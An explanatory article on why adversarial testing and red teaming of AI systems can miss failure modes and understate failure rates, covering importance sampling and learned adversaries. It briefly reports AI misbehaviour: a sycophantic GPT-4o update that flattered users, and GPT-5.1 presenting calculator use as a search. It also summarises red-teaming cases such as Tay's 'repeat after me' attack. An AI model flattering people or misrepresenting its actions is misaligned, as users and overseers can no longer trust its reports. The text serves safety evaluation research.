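# How adversarial search for AI failures can miss whole failure modes, and how to tell

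## What adversarial search is asked to do

Adversarial search means testing an AI system on inputs that people or an algorithm have chosen because they are likely to make it fail. For chatbots and other language models, this is usually called red teaming. Engineers who test aircraft controllers and driverless cars in simulation do much the same thing and call it safety validation. Searching for rare failures takes fewer tests than waiting for them to occur by chance, since a system that fails once in a million uses will pass almost any ordinary test. Some testers then use what they found to estimate how often the system will fail in use. That estimate can be far too low if the search found only some of the ways the system fails.

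*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind trained one language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from another, a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The most successful version of the attacker got an offensive reply over 40% of the time, or more than a thousand times on a test set of 2,598 questions. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned mostly to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

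Suppose a developer had relied on this attacker alone and retrained the chatbot until it answered questions about invisibility politely. Running the attacker's questions again would have turned up few failures. Users would still have met others, because Perez and colleagues used different prompts to get the same chatbot to give out real hospital phone numbers as its own, leak private training data and discuss some groups of people more offensively than others. They did not rely on one attacker themselves, and they warned that their method would not find every "critical oversight", a phrase Microsoft had used about its chatbot Tay. Microsoft took Tay down in 2016 after Twitter users got it to post abuse, partly by telling it to "repeat after me". According to CNN (2016), the company said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

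Trained attackers still narrow their search in this way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three training runs in which attack success rose while the diversity of the attacks fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 of the untrained attacker's. Testers can also narrow a search by deciding beforehand what to look for. In 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the tests that could have blocked the launch dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user. It added, "We also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" (reprinted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*).

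### Three tasks

A tester may want to find one failure, find every kind of failure, or estimate how often failures will occur in use. People use the same tools for all three goals and often report the results together, but finding one failure provides little evidence about which other kinds exist or how common failures will be.

Finding one failure is enough to show that a system breaks its specification, or to start debugging it. Engineers call this falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding any input that leads to a violation. The search can therefore stop at the first failure. The survey also defines a stricter version, finding the failing input that is most probable in real use. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance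 Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that falsification methods usually end up at one failure, for instance the likeliest or the most serious, without exploring the rest of the space. Attacks on language models show a similar pattern. In the comparisons in *RedTopic* (2025), the existing methods that succeeded more often covered fewer topics, while variety of wording had no clear relation to success. A set of attacks can therefore vary in wording and still all concern one topic.

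Finding every kind of failure is harder, partly because a tester who has found ten kinds has no result that rules out an eleventh. According to *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), searching by crafting prompts gives no systematic guarantee of covering the space of possible failures. Sometimes ordinary traffic exposes a kind that nobody had thought to list. In a case called "calculator hacking", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI later concluded that it would have caught this before release by replaying past users' conversations with the new model, a method it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

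Estimating how often failures will occur also requires knowing how often each input turns up in real use. The attack success rate, the share of the attacker's attempts that make the system fail, leaves this out. Perez and colleagues' chatbot gave offensive replies to over 40% of the trained attacker's questions and to 3.7% of half a million questions from a model with no such training, but neither figure is the rate that users would have seen. Hard cases can also be a poor guide to how failure rates will change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Prompts selected because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well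 as chance. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it in 12 of the 13. Thirteen cases are not many, but the comparison was fair to the hard prompts, since they too came from real users.

The tasks depend on one another to some extent. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who estimates the failure probability well also achieves falsification and finds the most likely failure, because the estimate requires a picture of where the failures lie. The tester may still miss some kinds of failure, since an estimate can be accurate without including a kind so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the total. Nor can the tester infer a failure rate from having found a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that a failure search needs to find only one failure,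 whereas an efficient estimate has to sample from all the possible failures.

### Inputs, failures and failure modes

Let x be an input, which might be a question, a whole conversation up to the user's latest message, or the shape of a simulated racetrack. The *deployment distribution*, p, gives the probability of each input in real use. The *proposal distribution*, q, gives the probability that the test draws each input. A trained attacker is a q that an algorithm has learned. A human red team also has a q of sorts, though nobody can write it down.

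The *failure set* is the set of inputs on which the system fails. Many AI systems respond partly at random, so that the same question fails on one try and passes on the next. Uesato and colleagues allow for this with a function f(x), the chance that the system fails when it receives x. The probability of failure in use is then

P = Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs (or becomes an integral, if the inputs are continuous). For a system with no randomness f(x) is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it, and P is simply the share of real use that falls inside the set. For a random system the failure set contains every input with f(x) above zero.

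A *failure mode* is a group of inputs that make the system fail in the same way, separated from other such groups by inputs that do not cause failure. This definition combines two criteria, a separate region of input space and a shared cause, which can group failures differently. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulate an oscillator under random shaking, which fails if its displacement after two seconds is above an upper limit or below a lower one. They count two modes, and the failing inputs do form two separate regions, but an engineer would attribute both to too much shaking. Their other physical example is a ground-avoidance system that has to pull an F-16 out of a dive. It can fail by letting the plane hit the ground or by stalling it, and drift in the same roll and pitch sensors can cause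 either accident.

Language models have the same problem in a messier form. Some of the offensive replies that Perez and colleagues collected were discriminatory jokes that the chatbot recited from its training data. Unrelated questions might trigger the same joke, so one cause could produce failures in many regions. Removing the jokes from the training data could prevent all of these failures, while blocking the word "invisible" would prevent only those in one region and leave the cause in place. To look for patterns, Perez and colleagues sorted the failing questions into 100 clusters by the similarity of their words. They chose that number themselves, so it isn't a count of the chatbot's failure modes.

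A tester who wants to repair a failure needs to know its cause. Estimating how likely the failure is depends more on which regions of the input space the search covers, because a sampler that never enters a region leaves that region's probability out of the estimate, even if the tester understands the cause perfectly.

### Why plain sampling is slow

The direct way to estimate P is to draw inputs from p, run the system on each and count the failures. This doesn't require knowing where the failures are, but it takes many tests.

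If each test has probability P of failing, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for P gives the 95% upper bound, the largest failure probability that is still plausible after n passes. For small P the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests with no failures support a bound of about one in a hundred, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures.

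Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing starting positions at random would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. The problem is worse for chatbots because they are used so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information across billions of requests. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

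Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. When failures are rare, the relative error of the plain estimate (its standard error divided by the estimate) is about 1/√(nP), where n is the number of tests and P is the probability of failure. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about a hundred million tests.

The 3/n rule also requires the tests to be independent and drawn from p. If a red team draws its inputs from some other distribution q and finds no failures, 3/n bounds the failure rate under q. After the imaginary repair of the chatbot above, 300 clean answers to fresh questions about invisibility would show that such questions now fail less than about one time in a hundred, but would provide no evidence about failures involving phone numbers.

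### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to test where failures are common and still estimate their probability in ordinary use. The tester draws inputs from q, runs the system, and multiplies each result by the *importance weight* w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which corrects for how much the search over- or under-sampled that input. With cᵢ equal to 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 if it did not, the estimate after n tests is

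P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ.

Take an invented case. One real question in 10,000 is about invisibility, the chatbot always fails on these and never on anything else, and the attacker asks about invisibility half the time. Treating all such questions as one input, and supposing that 500 of 1,000 tests fail, the arithmetic is:

- weight of each failure: 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002
- estimate: (500 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.0001

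The attack success rate is 50%, and the estimated probability of failure in use is correct at one in 10,000, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about ten million tests to be as accurate, and 1,000 tests would most likely produce no failures.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true P, provided that q(x) is positive wherever p(x)f(x) is positive, that is, for every failure that can occur in use. The attacker can therefore skip harmless inputs, and inputs that never occur in use, without biasing the estimate. If it can never produce some group of failures that users do run into, the estimate falls short on average by exactly the probability of that group, and more tests from the same q will not help. Even when the condition holds, a tester usually has only one run, and the estimate from that run can still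 differ from P. How much it can differ depends partly on whether the run reached the dominating points, which are the most likely failing inputs in each part of the failure set.

### Where p comes from

All of this assumes that p is known. In a simulator, the tester can specify it. Corso and colleagues note that p may come from expert knowledge or from data, and Uesato and colleagues confine their adversary to starting conditions that the chosen distribution can produce. For a chatbot in public use, the nearest thing to p is a sample of past conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million of them, but left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining use. Usage also shifts with new features, world events and the seasons. Even with good inputs, a forecast can be wrong. For calculator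 hacking in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, apparently mostly because the test environment differed from the live one.

These are ordinary measurement problems. People ask a given sort of question at some actual rate, and a better sample gives a closer estimate of it. So for accidents in ordinary use, p is well defined even if the tester knows it only roughly.

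A hostile user makes p much harder to define, because such a user picks inputs for the failures they cause. An input's frequency then depends on who has discovered it and whether they have told anyone. Before Tay's launch, "repeat after me" would have been rare in any sample of everyday conversation, but that frequency was useless once people had noticed what the phrase did. A tester can still assume a population of attackers with particular habits and estimate a failure probability for it, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. A determined attacker needs only one failure, so it may be more useful to know whether one exists and how much effort it takes to find.

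## Estimating a failure probability with a learned adversary

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that covers the failures, which is hard to build when the tester has seen hardly any. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues published an early solution. An agent fails often while it is learning, so they used the failures in its training log to predict where the finished agent would fail. They concentrated their tests there and reweighted the results. Later methods have changed most of the details but kept the same overall approach.

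They tried it on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a racing car, the input x is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the second, an agent tries to keep a humanoid standing, and x is the humanoid's starting pose.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The finished humanoid agent fell too rarely to train a predictor on its failures. Earlier versions fell much more often, and the training log held the starting pose and outcome of every episode. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on this data to predict the outcome from the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They excluded data from the first part of training, when the agent failed very often. For the finished agent starting in pose x, the network gives f̂(x), an estimate of the true failure probability f(x).

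Computing f̂(x) takes very little compute compared with running an episode, so a tester can score thousands of inputs for each one the agent attempts. To find a single failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), ran the agent on the one with the highest score, and repeated this with a fresh batch until the agent failed. If the predictor were perfect, rerunning the single riskiest input would be even faster, but fresh batches gave some protection against the predictor's mistakes.

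The predictor's scores only need to be right relative to each other. If the predictor rates every input as ten times too likely to fail, the ranking stays the same, and the factor of ten cancels in the estimate described next. The weaker agents can therefore fail far more often than the finished one, as long as they fail on the same sorts of input.

### From the predictor to an estimate

To estimate the failure probability, the tester follows four steps:

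1. Draw an input x from the deployment distribution p.
2. Keep it with probability f̂(x)^α, where α is a number the tester chooses. Otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent on the input. If it fails, add 1/f̂(x)^α to a running total.
4. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply by Z, the average of f̂(x)^α over a large separate sample from p.

This is importance sampling with the proposal q(x) = p(x) f̂(x)^α / Z. If α is 1/2, the tester keeps an input with a score of 0.01 one time in ten, and a failure on it counts ten times as much as a failure on an input with a score of 1. The procedure only requires drawing from p, so it would also work if the tester had no formula for p, only a large sample of past inputs.

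The best value of α depends on whether the outcome is random. The average of the estimate is P whatever the proposal, so minimising its variance means minimising the average squared contribution of a test, which is

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ p(x) √f(x))², with equality when q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x). With a perfect predictor, α should therefore be 1/2. If the system has no randomness, f(x) is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best proposal draws only failing inputs, in proportion to p.

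Setting α to 1/2 can give a lower variance than the seemingly more natural choice of 1, which tests inputs in proportion to their chance of failing. Suppose that two groups of inputs are equally common in use, and that the agent always fails on group A, fails one time in a hundred on group B, and never fails on anything else. With α = 1, group B gets about one test in a hundred and produces a failure about once in 10,000 tests, but that failure carries a hundred times the weight of a failure in group A. Most runs therefore include no failures from group B, and the few that do overestimate the failure probability. With α = 1/2, group B gets one test in eleven and its failures carry ten times the weight of those in group A, which cuts the variance to about a fifth. If every input has at least some chance of failing, α = 1 gives exactly the same variance as plain sampling.

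A real predictor makes mistakes, so Uesato and colleagues left α adjustable. They suggest raising it if the predictor tends to score inputs too high and lowering it if the predictor tends to score them too low. Lowering α brings the proposal closer to p, and at α = 0 the method becomes plain sampling from p.

### What the experiments found

The learned adversary needed far fewer episodes than plain sampling, both to find a first failure and to estimate the failure probability.

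| Task | Goal | Episodes with the learned adversary | Episodes with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | First failure | 5 | 1,000 |
| Driving | Estimate within a factor of three | 750 | 11,000 |
| Humanoid | First failure | 33 | 110,000 |
| Humanoid | Estimate within a factor of three | 15,000 | 510,000 |

The figures for the first failure are medians over five agents. The other figures are the number of episodes needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall between P/3 and 3P. For the humanoid, the improvement was much larger for finding a failure (about 3,100-fold) than for estimating how often failures occur (34-fold). The improvement is also smaller when the time spent training the predictor is included. Plain sampling took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the learned adversary took six minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, an overall speed-up of about 61-fold.

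The researchers also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In the plain tests, 36 of them never fell, so the researchers could not use those tests to rank the 36 against each other. With the learned estimator, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they chose with the plain tests.

These results are credible because Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure probabilities separately, with 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the predictor had missed most of the failure probability, the estimates would have been visibly low. But an estimate could be off by a factor of three and still count as a success, so an estimator that missed a failure mode behind half of all falls would have passed with an estimate near P/2. Uesato and colleagues also took the estimator's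 low variance as a sign that it covered all the failures, but that is weaker evidence than the comparison with separately measured probabilities.

### Do weaker agents fail in related ways?

The method depends on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues admit that the approach "is insufficient" if the finished agent's failure modes are nothing like those of the earlier versions.

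Some evidence comes from a simpler adversary, run for comparison, that replayed the inputs that had caused failures in training, starting with the most recent. For the typical humanoid agent, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, which is fewer than plain sampling needed but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. Replay found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, and none in driving. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test, and fewer than 20 of their training failures were on tracks that the test could produce.

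The predictor did much better on the same agents. Even for the hardest humanoid agent, it needed only 56 episodes on average to find a fall. The agent had therefore learned to handle the exact poses that once made it fall, but not similar ones, and the predictor could generalise from the old poses to the new. The result supports the assumption for at least some failures, but it doesn't show that every failure of the finished agent resembled one in the log.

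More recently, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much failures change during training. In *DreamTest*, they reran logged inputs from the training of three other agents on the finished versions. One agent parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one drives a small car round a track using camera images. The finished humanoid agent survived 439 starting positions from which it had fallen during training, and fell from 406 that it had earlier survived. More than half of its falls came from positions that the log recorded as safe.

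Some of those changes are probably chance. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used the same three tasks and reran each humanoid and driving test ten times because those two simulators are random. They saw no need to rerun the parking tests. About three in ten of the finished parking agent's failures were on inputs that it had passed during training, so training had evidently created failures as well as removing them.

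A new failing input need not belong to a new failure mode, though. Xu and colleagues found that predictors trained on the old outcomes ranked the new ones almost as well as the old ones. For the humanoid, a simple classifier scored 0.149 on the finished agent's outcomes and 0.153 on its predecessors' logged outcomes, using a measure on which random ranking would score about 0.07. Both scores are low, so the log wasn't very informative about either the finished agent or its predecessors.

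The same type of classifier did worse on inputs unlike those in the log. When Xu and colleagues tested the parking agent on target spaces absent from the training data, the classifier scored a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen passing one only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A sampler that followed those scores would have steered its tests away from the failures.

A predictor can also be biased towards one group of failures when the log contains several. Biagiola and Tonella ran the search half of the 2018 method on their parking agent, generating 100 inputs in each run. It found 13 failures per run on average, and all the failures in a run fell into just one of the two clusters into which the researchers had sorted the failing inputs. A search that started from logged failures and changed them step by step also found 13 on average, but these were split almost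 evenly between the clusters. Both searches used the same classifier, which recognised only 17% of the failures in held-out data because the researchers had deliberately put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every failure. That choice suits a search, which wastes a run on every false alarm, but not an estimate, where a false alarm wastes only one test and a missed group of failures can lower the result. The experiment didn't include the estimator, which spreads its tests more widely than the search does, so it doesn't show how far off an estimate would have been.

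### Plain sampling as a safeguard

Uesato and colleagues recognised that if the predictor scores some risky inputs too low, an estimate from a limited number of samples will often be below the true probability. They offer one reassurance, that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually scores inputs too high. This doesn't help with a failure mode that the weaker agents never had, because an error common to all inputs cancels, and the inputs that trigger that failure would still score low compared with the rest.

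For the humanoid they also used a network that compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the log and moves the pose's score towards one half if none is close. This is better protection because unfamiliar poses then get tested fairly often. It works only if the network's measure of closeness, learned from the old failures, reflects what is new about a pose.

Their last suggestion is to run plain sampling in parallel with the learned adversary. If plain sampling finds "at least several failures", the tester reports its estimate. Otherwise, the tester reports the estimate from the learned adversary. Since each method gets half the budget, the tester should never do more than twice as badly as with plain sampling alone.

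This works for failures that are common enough for plain sampling to find, but those are not the failures for which anyone needs a learned adversary. Take the humanoid figures, give each method 15,000 episodes, and count three failures as "several". Suppose the falls that the predictor knows about occur once in 110,000 episodes. The agent also has a second failure mode that occurs once in 20,000, and the predictor scores it so low that the learned adversary never tests it. Then:

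- expected failures in the plain sample: 15,000 × (1/20,000 + 1/110,000) ≈ 0.89
- chance that the plain sample contains fewer than three: about 94%
- average estimate from the learned adversary: 1 in 110,000
- true failure probability: about 1 in 17,000

About 94% of the time, a tester following the rule would report a figure that is typically six or seven times too low. The plain sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least three failures only if the agent failed about once in 2,400 episodes, which is 46 times the rate estimated with the learned adversary.

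Plain sampling would have served this tester better. If the whole budget of 30,000 episodes had gone to plain sampling and produced no failures, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one in 10,000, which is loose but correct. The guarantee of doing at most twice as badly applies only to the number of episodes needed for an accurate estimate. It doesn't cover cases where plain sampling would have given only a bound and the learned adversary gives a wrong number.

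The rule also discards useful evidence. In this example, the plain sample would contain at least one failure about 59% of the time, usually from the missed mode. A tester who checked the predictor's score for that failing input would find it very low and could infer that the predictor had a gap. But a 95% chance of seeing the missed mode at least once would take about 60,000 plain episodes, four times as many as the whole estimate took with the learned adversary.

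### Learned predictors and samplers since 2018

Any such method needs a signal that points towards failures before the tester has seen many of them. Much later work has looked for better signals than a log of passes and failures. When Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on simplified versions of their tasks, the logs held few failures for parking and driving, and replaying old failures did no better than random testing for parking and the humanoid. They then trained a predictor on how close each episode had come to failing. For the humanoid, testing with this predictor found 12 failures per 100 inputs, compared with three for a predictor trained only on passes and failures.

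Xu and colleagues use still more of the log, training a network on every step of every episode to predict how a new episode would unfold. With 50 simulator runs per search, their best versions found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the best rival predictors. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Biagiola and Tonella's tool so that the search rewards inputs that differ from one another as well as inputs that look likely to fail. All of these methods search for failures without estimating their probability.

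Some researchers adjust the proposal during the test. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a proposal that depends on the system's state at each step, whereas the 2018 method controls only the starting conditions. This proposal gave more accurate estimates than earlier importance samplers on four systems. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, train the predictor and the proposal on the same runs, aiming to need hundreds of runs instead of thousands. They warn that an earlier method of this type can miss isolated failure regions if its first samples are too alike. Their own method keeps mixing in draws from p, and they prove that it eventually reaches every region. However, the proof applies only as the number of runs grows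 without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the first few hundred runs will reach them all.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a finite number of tests. The method draws a fixed share of the tests straight from p, which keeps every importance weight below a known limit, and then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability that holds even if the predictor is wrong. In an experiment on a simulated quadrotor drone, the predictor did miss some failures. With 85% of a million tests drawn straight from p, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. That is a small gain on a failure that isn't very rare. The formula helps less with very rare failures, because at 95% confidence the bound from n tests can't fall below about 8.6/n,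 while plain sampling gives 3/n if it finds no failures.

Some researchers look for rare language model failures in the randomness of the replies instead of in the choice of input. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's reply contains some rare event. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model retuned to produce the event more often. They don't need examples of the event, because they can train the copy on a stand-in, such as the probability the model gives a particular word at each step, even when it outputs a different word.

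They tested this on two small models with events whose probability they could calculate independently. For words with a chance of between one in 100 million and one in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token passage from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. With the training of the copy included, the method was about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling. The advantage was smaller for events that could happen in more ways. The method cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when a passage had to contain three given words in a set order, but only up to 196 when the words could come in any order. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of covering all the orderings at once.

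*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need to train a proposal. It repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished replies whose internal representations suggest that the event is coming. The result still depends on how well those signals predict which replies will lead to the event.

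Yang and colleagues say that a guiding signal must give high scores to all the important ways the event can happen. It may also give high scores to many harmless replies, since those only waste samples. They add a penalty that discourages the retuned copy from concentrating on a few ways of failing. The penalty cannot recover a way of failing that the signal consistently scores too low.

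## How a missed failure mode produces a confident underestimate

If a proposal distribution almost never reaches one group of failures, the estimated failure probability will usually be too low. Its error bar will usually be too small as well, because the tester calculates both from the same draws. Specialists in rare-event simulation, who estimate things like the chance that a queue overflows, have studied this problem since at least the 1990s. In simple cases they can calculate how wrong the estimate will be, and they have found conditions under which missing some failures does little harm.

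### Rate functions and dominating points

We can picture inputs as points on a map with a round hill, where the height at each point is the probability of that input in real use. Ordinary inputs are near the summit. The failures are far down the slopes, in one region to the east and another to the south-west. Far from the summit, a short step outwards cuts the height by a large factor, so most of a region's probability lies close to its highest point, which is its most likely failing input. In this picture, the highest points of the two regions are the dominating points.

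The *rate function*, I(x), measures on a logarithmic scale how unlikely an input is. It is zero at the average input and grows as inputs become less likely. The probability of a failure region is roughly e^(−I(a)), where a is the region's dominating point. If the input is a single number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then I(x) = x²/2. For the region x ≥ 4, this gives e^(−8), or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is about ten times the exact probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The rate function is more accurate for comparing regions. By this estimate, x ≤ −3.5 is about 6.5 times as likely as x ≥ 4, and the exact ratio is 7.3.

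Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give the general definitions. For an input X with any number of components, let λ(s) = log E[e^(s·X)], where E is the average over real use. The rate function is then

I(y) = max over s of { s·y − λ(s) }.

For the standard normal distribution, λ(s) is s²/2, so the maximum is at s = y and equals y²/2. For a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the rate function is ½(y − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − m), which is half the squared distance from y to the mean, measured in standard deviations.

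Let s_a be the value of s that gives the maximum when y = a. It is also the gradient of I at a, so it points in the direction in which inputs become unlikely fastest. A set of failing inputs is a *dominating set*, and its members are dominating points, if it meets two conditions:

1. For every failing input x, at least one point a in the set satisfies s_a·(x − a) ≥ 0.
2. Removing any point from the set would break the first condition.

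On the map, the first condition corresponds to a straight line through the eastern dominating point, tangent to the hill's contour there. The eastern point accounts for all the failing inputs beyond that line. The south-western region lies on the near side, so it needs its own dominating point. For normal distributions, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler form of the condition, (a − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − a) ≥ 0.

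Dominating points don't correspond one-to-one with failure modes. A single connected region that curves around the hill can need many dominating points, while two separate regions beyond the same line need only one in total. This difference explains why leaving out dominating points seemed to do no harm in some experiments.

### Why one shifted proposal can fail

A natural way to build a proposal distribution is to find the likeliest failing input, a, and move the centre of the deployment distribution there. About half the draws will then typically be failures. For a normal distribution, the importance weight of an input x is

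w(x) = e^(−I(a)) × e^(−s_a·(x − a)).

For failing inputs beyond the line through a, the second factor is at most 1, so their weights are at most e^(−I(a)) and the estimate settles quickly. For failing inputs on the near side of the line, the second factor is greater than 1 and grows exponentially with distance from the line. These inputs rarely appear in the sample, but when one does, its weight can be enormous.

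Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, built examples in which the variance of this standard type of proposal shrank more slowly than that of plain sampling as the event became rarer, or even grew. In one type of example, the variance was infinite. In all of them, the rare event could happen in more than one way. They also gave an estimator for each example that provably worked well, by explicitly giving weight to the less likely ways that the standard recipe had ignored.

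### A worked example

Suppose that the input x follows the standard normal distribution in real use, and that the system fails if x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.5. The failure set of the shaken oscillator that Kruse and colleagues simulated also has two separate regions. The two dominating points are 4 and −3.5. The true failure probability is the sum of two parts:

- probability that x ≥ 4: 3.17 × 10⁻⁵
- probability that x ≤ −3.5: 2.33 × 10⁻⁴
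- total: 2.64 × 10⁻⁴

Suppose also that the search has found only the upper region, so the tester draws 10,000 inputs from N(4, 1), the normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. About 5,000 of these inputs fail. The importance weight of an input x is w(x) = e^(8 − 4x).

A draw from N(4, 1) has to land 7.5 standard deviations below its mean to reach the lower region, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The probability that at least one of the 10,000 draws gets there is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. So in practically every run, all the failures come from the upper region and the estimate is close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 12% of the true value.

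The tester next calculates the standard error. Among draws that never leave the upper region, the average squared contribution of a test is e¹⁶ × P(Z ≥ 8), or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing this by the squared mean, (3.17 × 10⁻⁵)², gives 5.5, so the ratio of variance to squared mean is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. With 10,000 draws, the relative error is √(4.5/10,000), or 2.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is more than 300 standard errors above the estimate.

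The lower region adds e¹⁶ × P(Z ≤ 0.5), or about 6.1 million, to the average squared contribution. Almost all of the estimator's variance therefore comes from failures that the run will never contain.

| Quantity | True value | Typical value from 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Variance of one test divided by squared mean | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 4.5 |
| Relative error of the estimate | 94,000 | 0.021 |

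Drawing more inputs from the same proposal makes the result more misleading. With a million draws, the reported relative error falls to 0.2% while the estimate stays the same. A tester would need about 94 trillion draws to have a 95% chance of reaching the lower region even once. Other checks calculated from the weights, such as the effective sample size, have the same limitation.

Plain sampling would have done better here. Ten thousand inputs drawn from the deployment distribution would contain 2.6 failures on average, with a 90% chance that at least one came from the missed region. Plain sampling does better only because the missed failures are fairly common. If the system failed at x ≥ 8 or x ≤ −7 instead, 10,000 plain draws would almost certainly contain no failures. The shifted sampler, now centred on 8, would give an estimate roughly 2,000 times too low, with a reported relative error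 of about 3%.

The underestimate doesn't depend on the bell curve. Suppose the invented chatbot that fails on every question about invisibility also fails on every request for a phone number. Users make such a request once in 1,000 questions, and the attacker once in a billion. A run of 1,000 tests will still give a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of 3%, although the true rate is now 11 in 10,000.

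### How an unbiased estimate can be wrong in almost every run

The estimator in the worked example is unbiased because N(4, 1) gives every failing input some probability, however small. Its average over all possible runs is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴, but almost every run gives about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

The runs that make up the difference are extremely rare, and their estimates are far too high. About one run in three billion contains a draw from the lower region. That draw has a weight of at least e²², or 3.6 billion, and about twice that on average. Even after division by 10,000, it pushes the estimate to around 700,000, though a probability can't exceed 1. Averaged over three billion runs, that one estimate adds about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is the probability of the missed region.

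The estimator is therefore unbiased only because rare, very large estimates offset the usual ones, which are too low. A tester who runs the evaluation once should expect an underestimate. Unbiasedness would reassure only someone who could average the results of billions of runs.

Arief and colleagues proved that this happens in general, not just with the numbers chosen here. Their theorem concerns a standard normal input and a system that fails if x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester samples from N(γ, 1), so the proposal covers only the first region. In the worked example γ is 4 and k is 0.875. The theorem has two parts:

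1. The true ratio of variance to squared mean grows exponentially as γ increases.
2. If the number of draws n grows only as a power of γ, the estimate is very likely to be close to P(X ≥ γ), which is less than the true failure probability. The chance that it differs from P(X ≥ γ) by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²).

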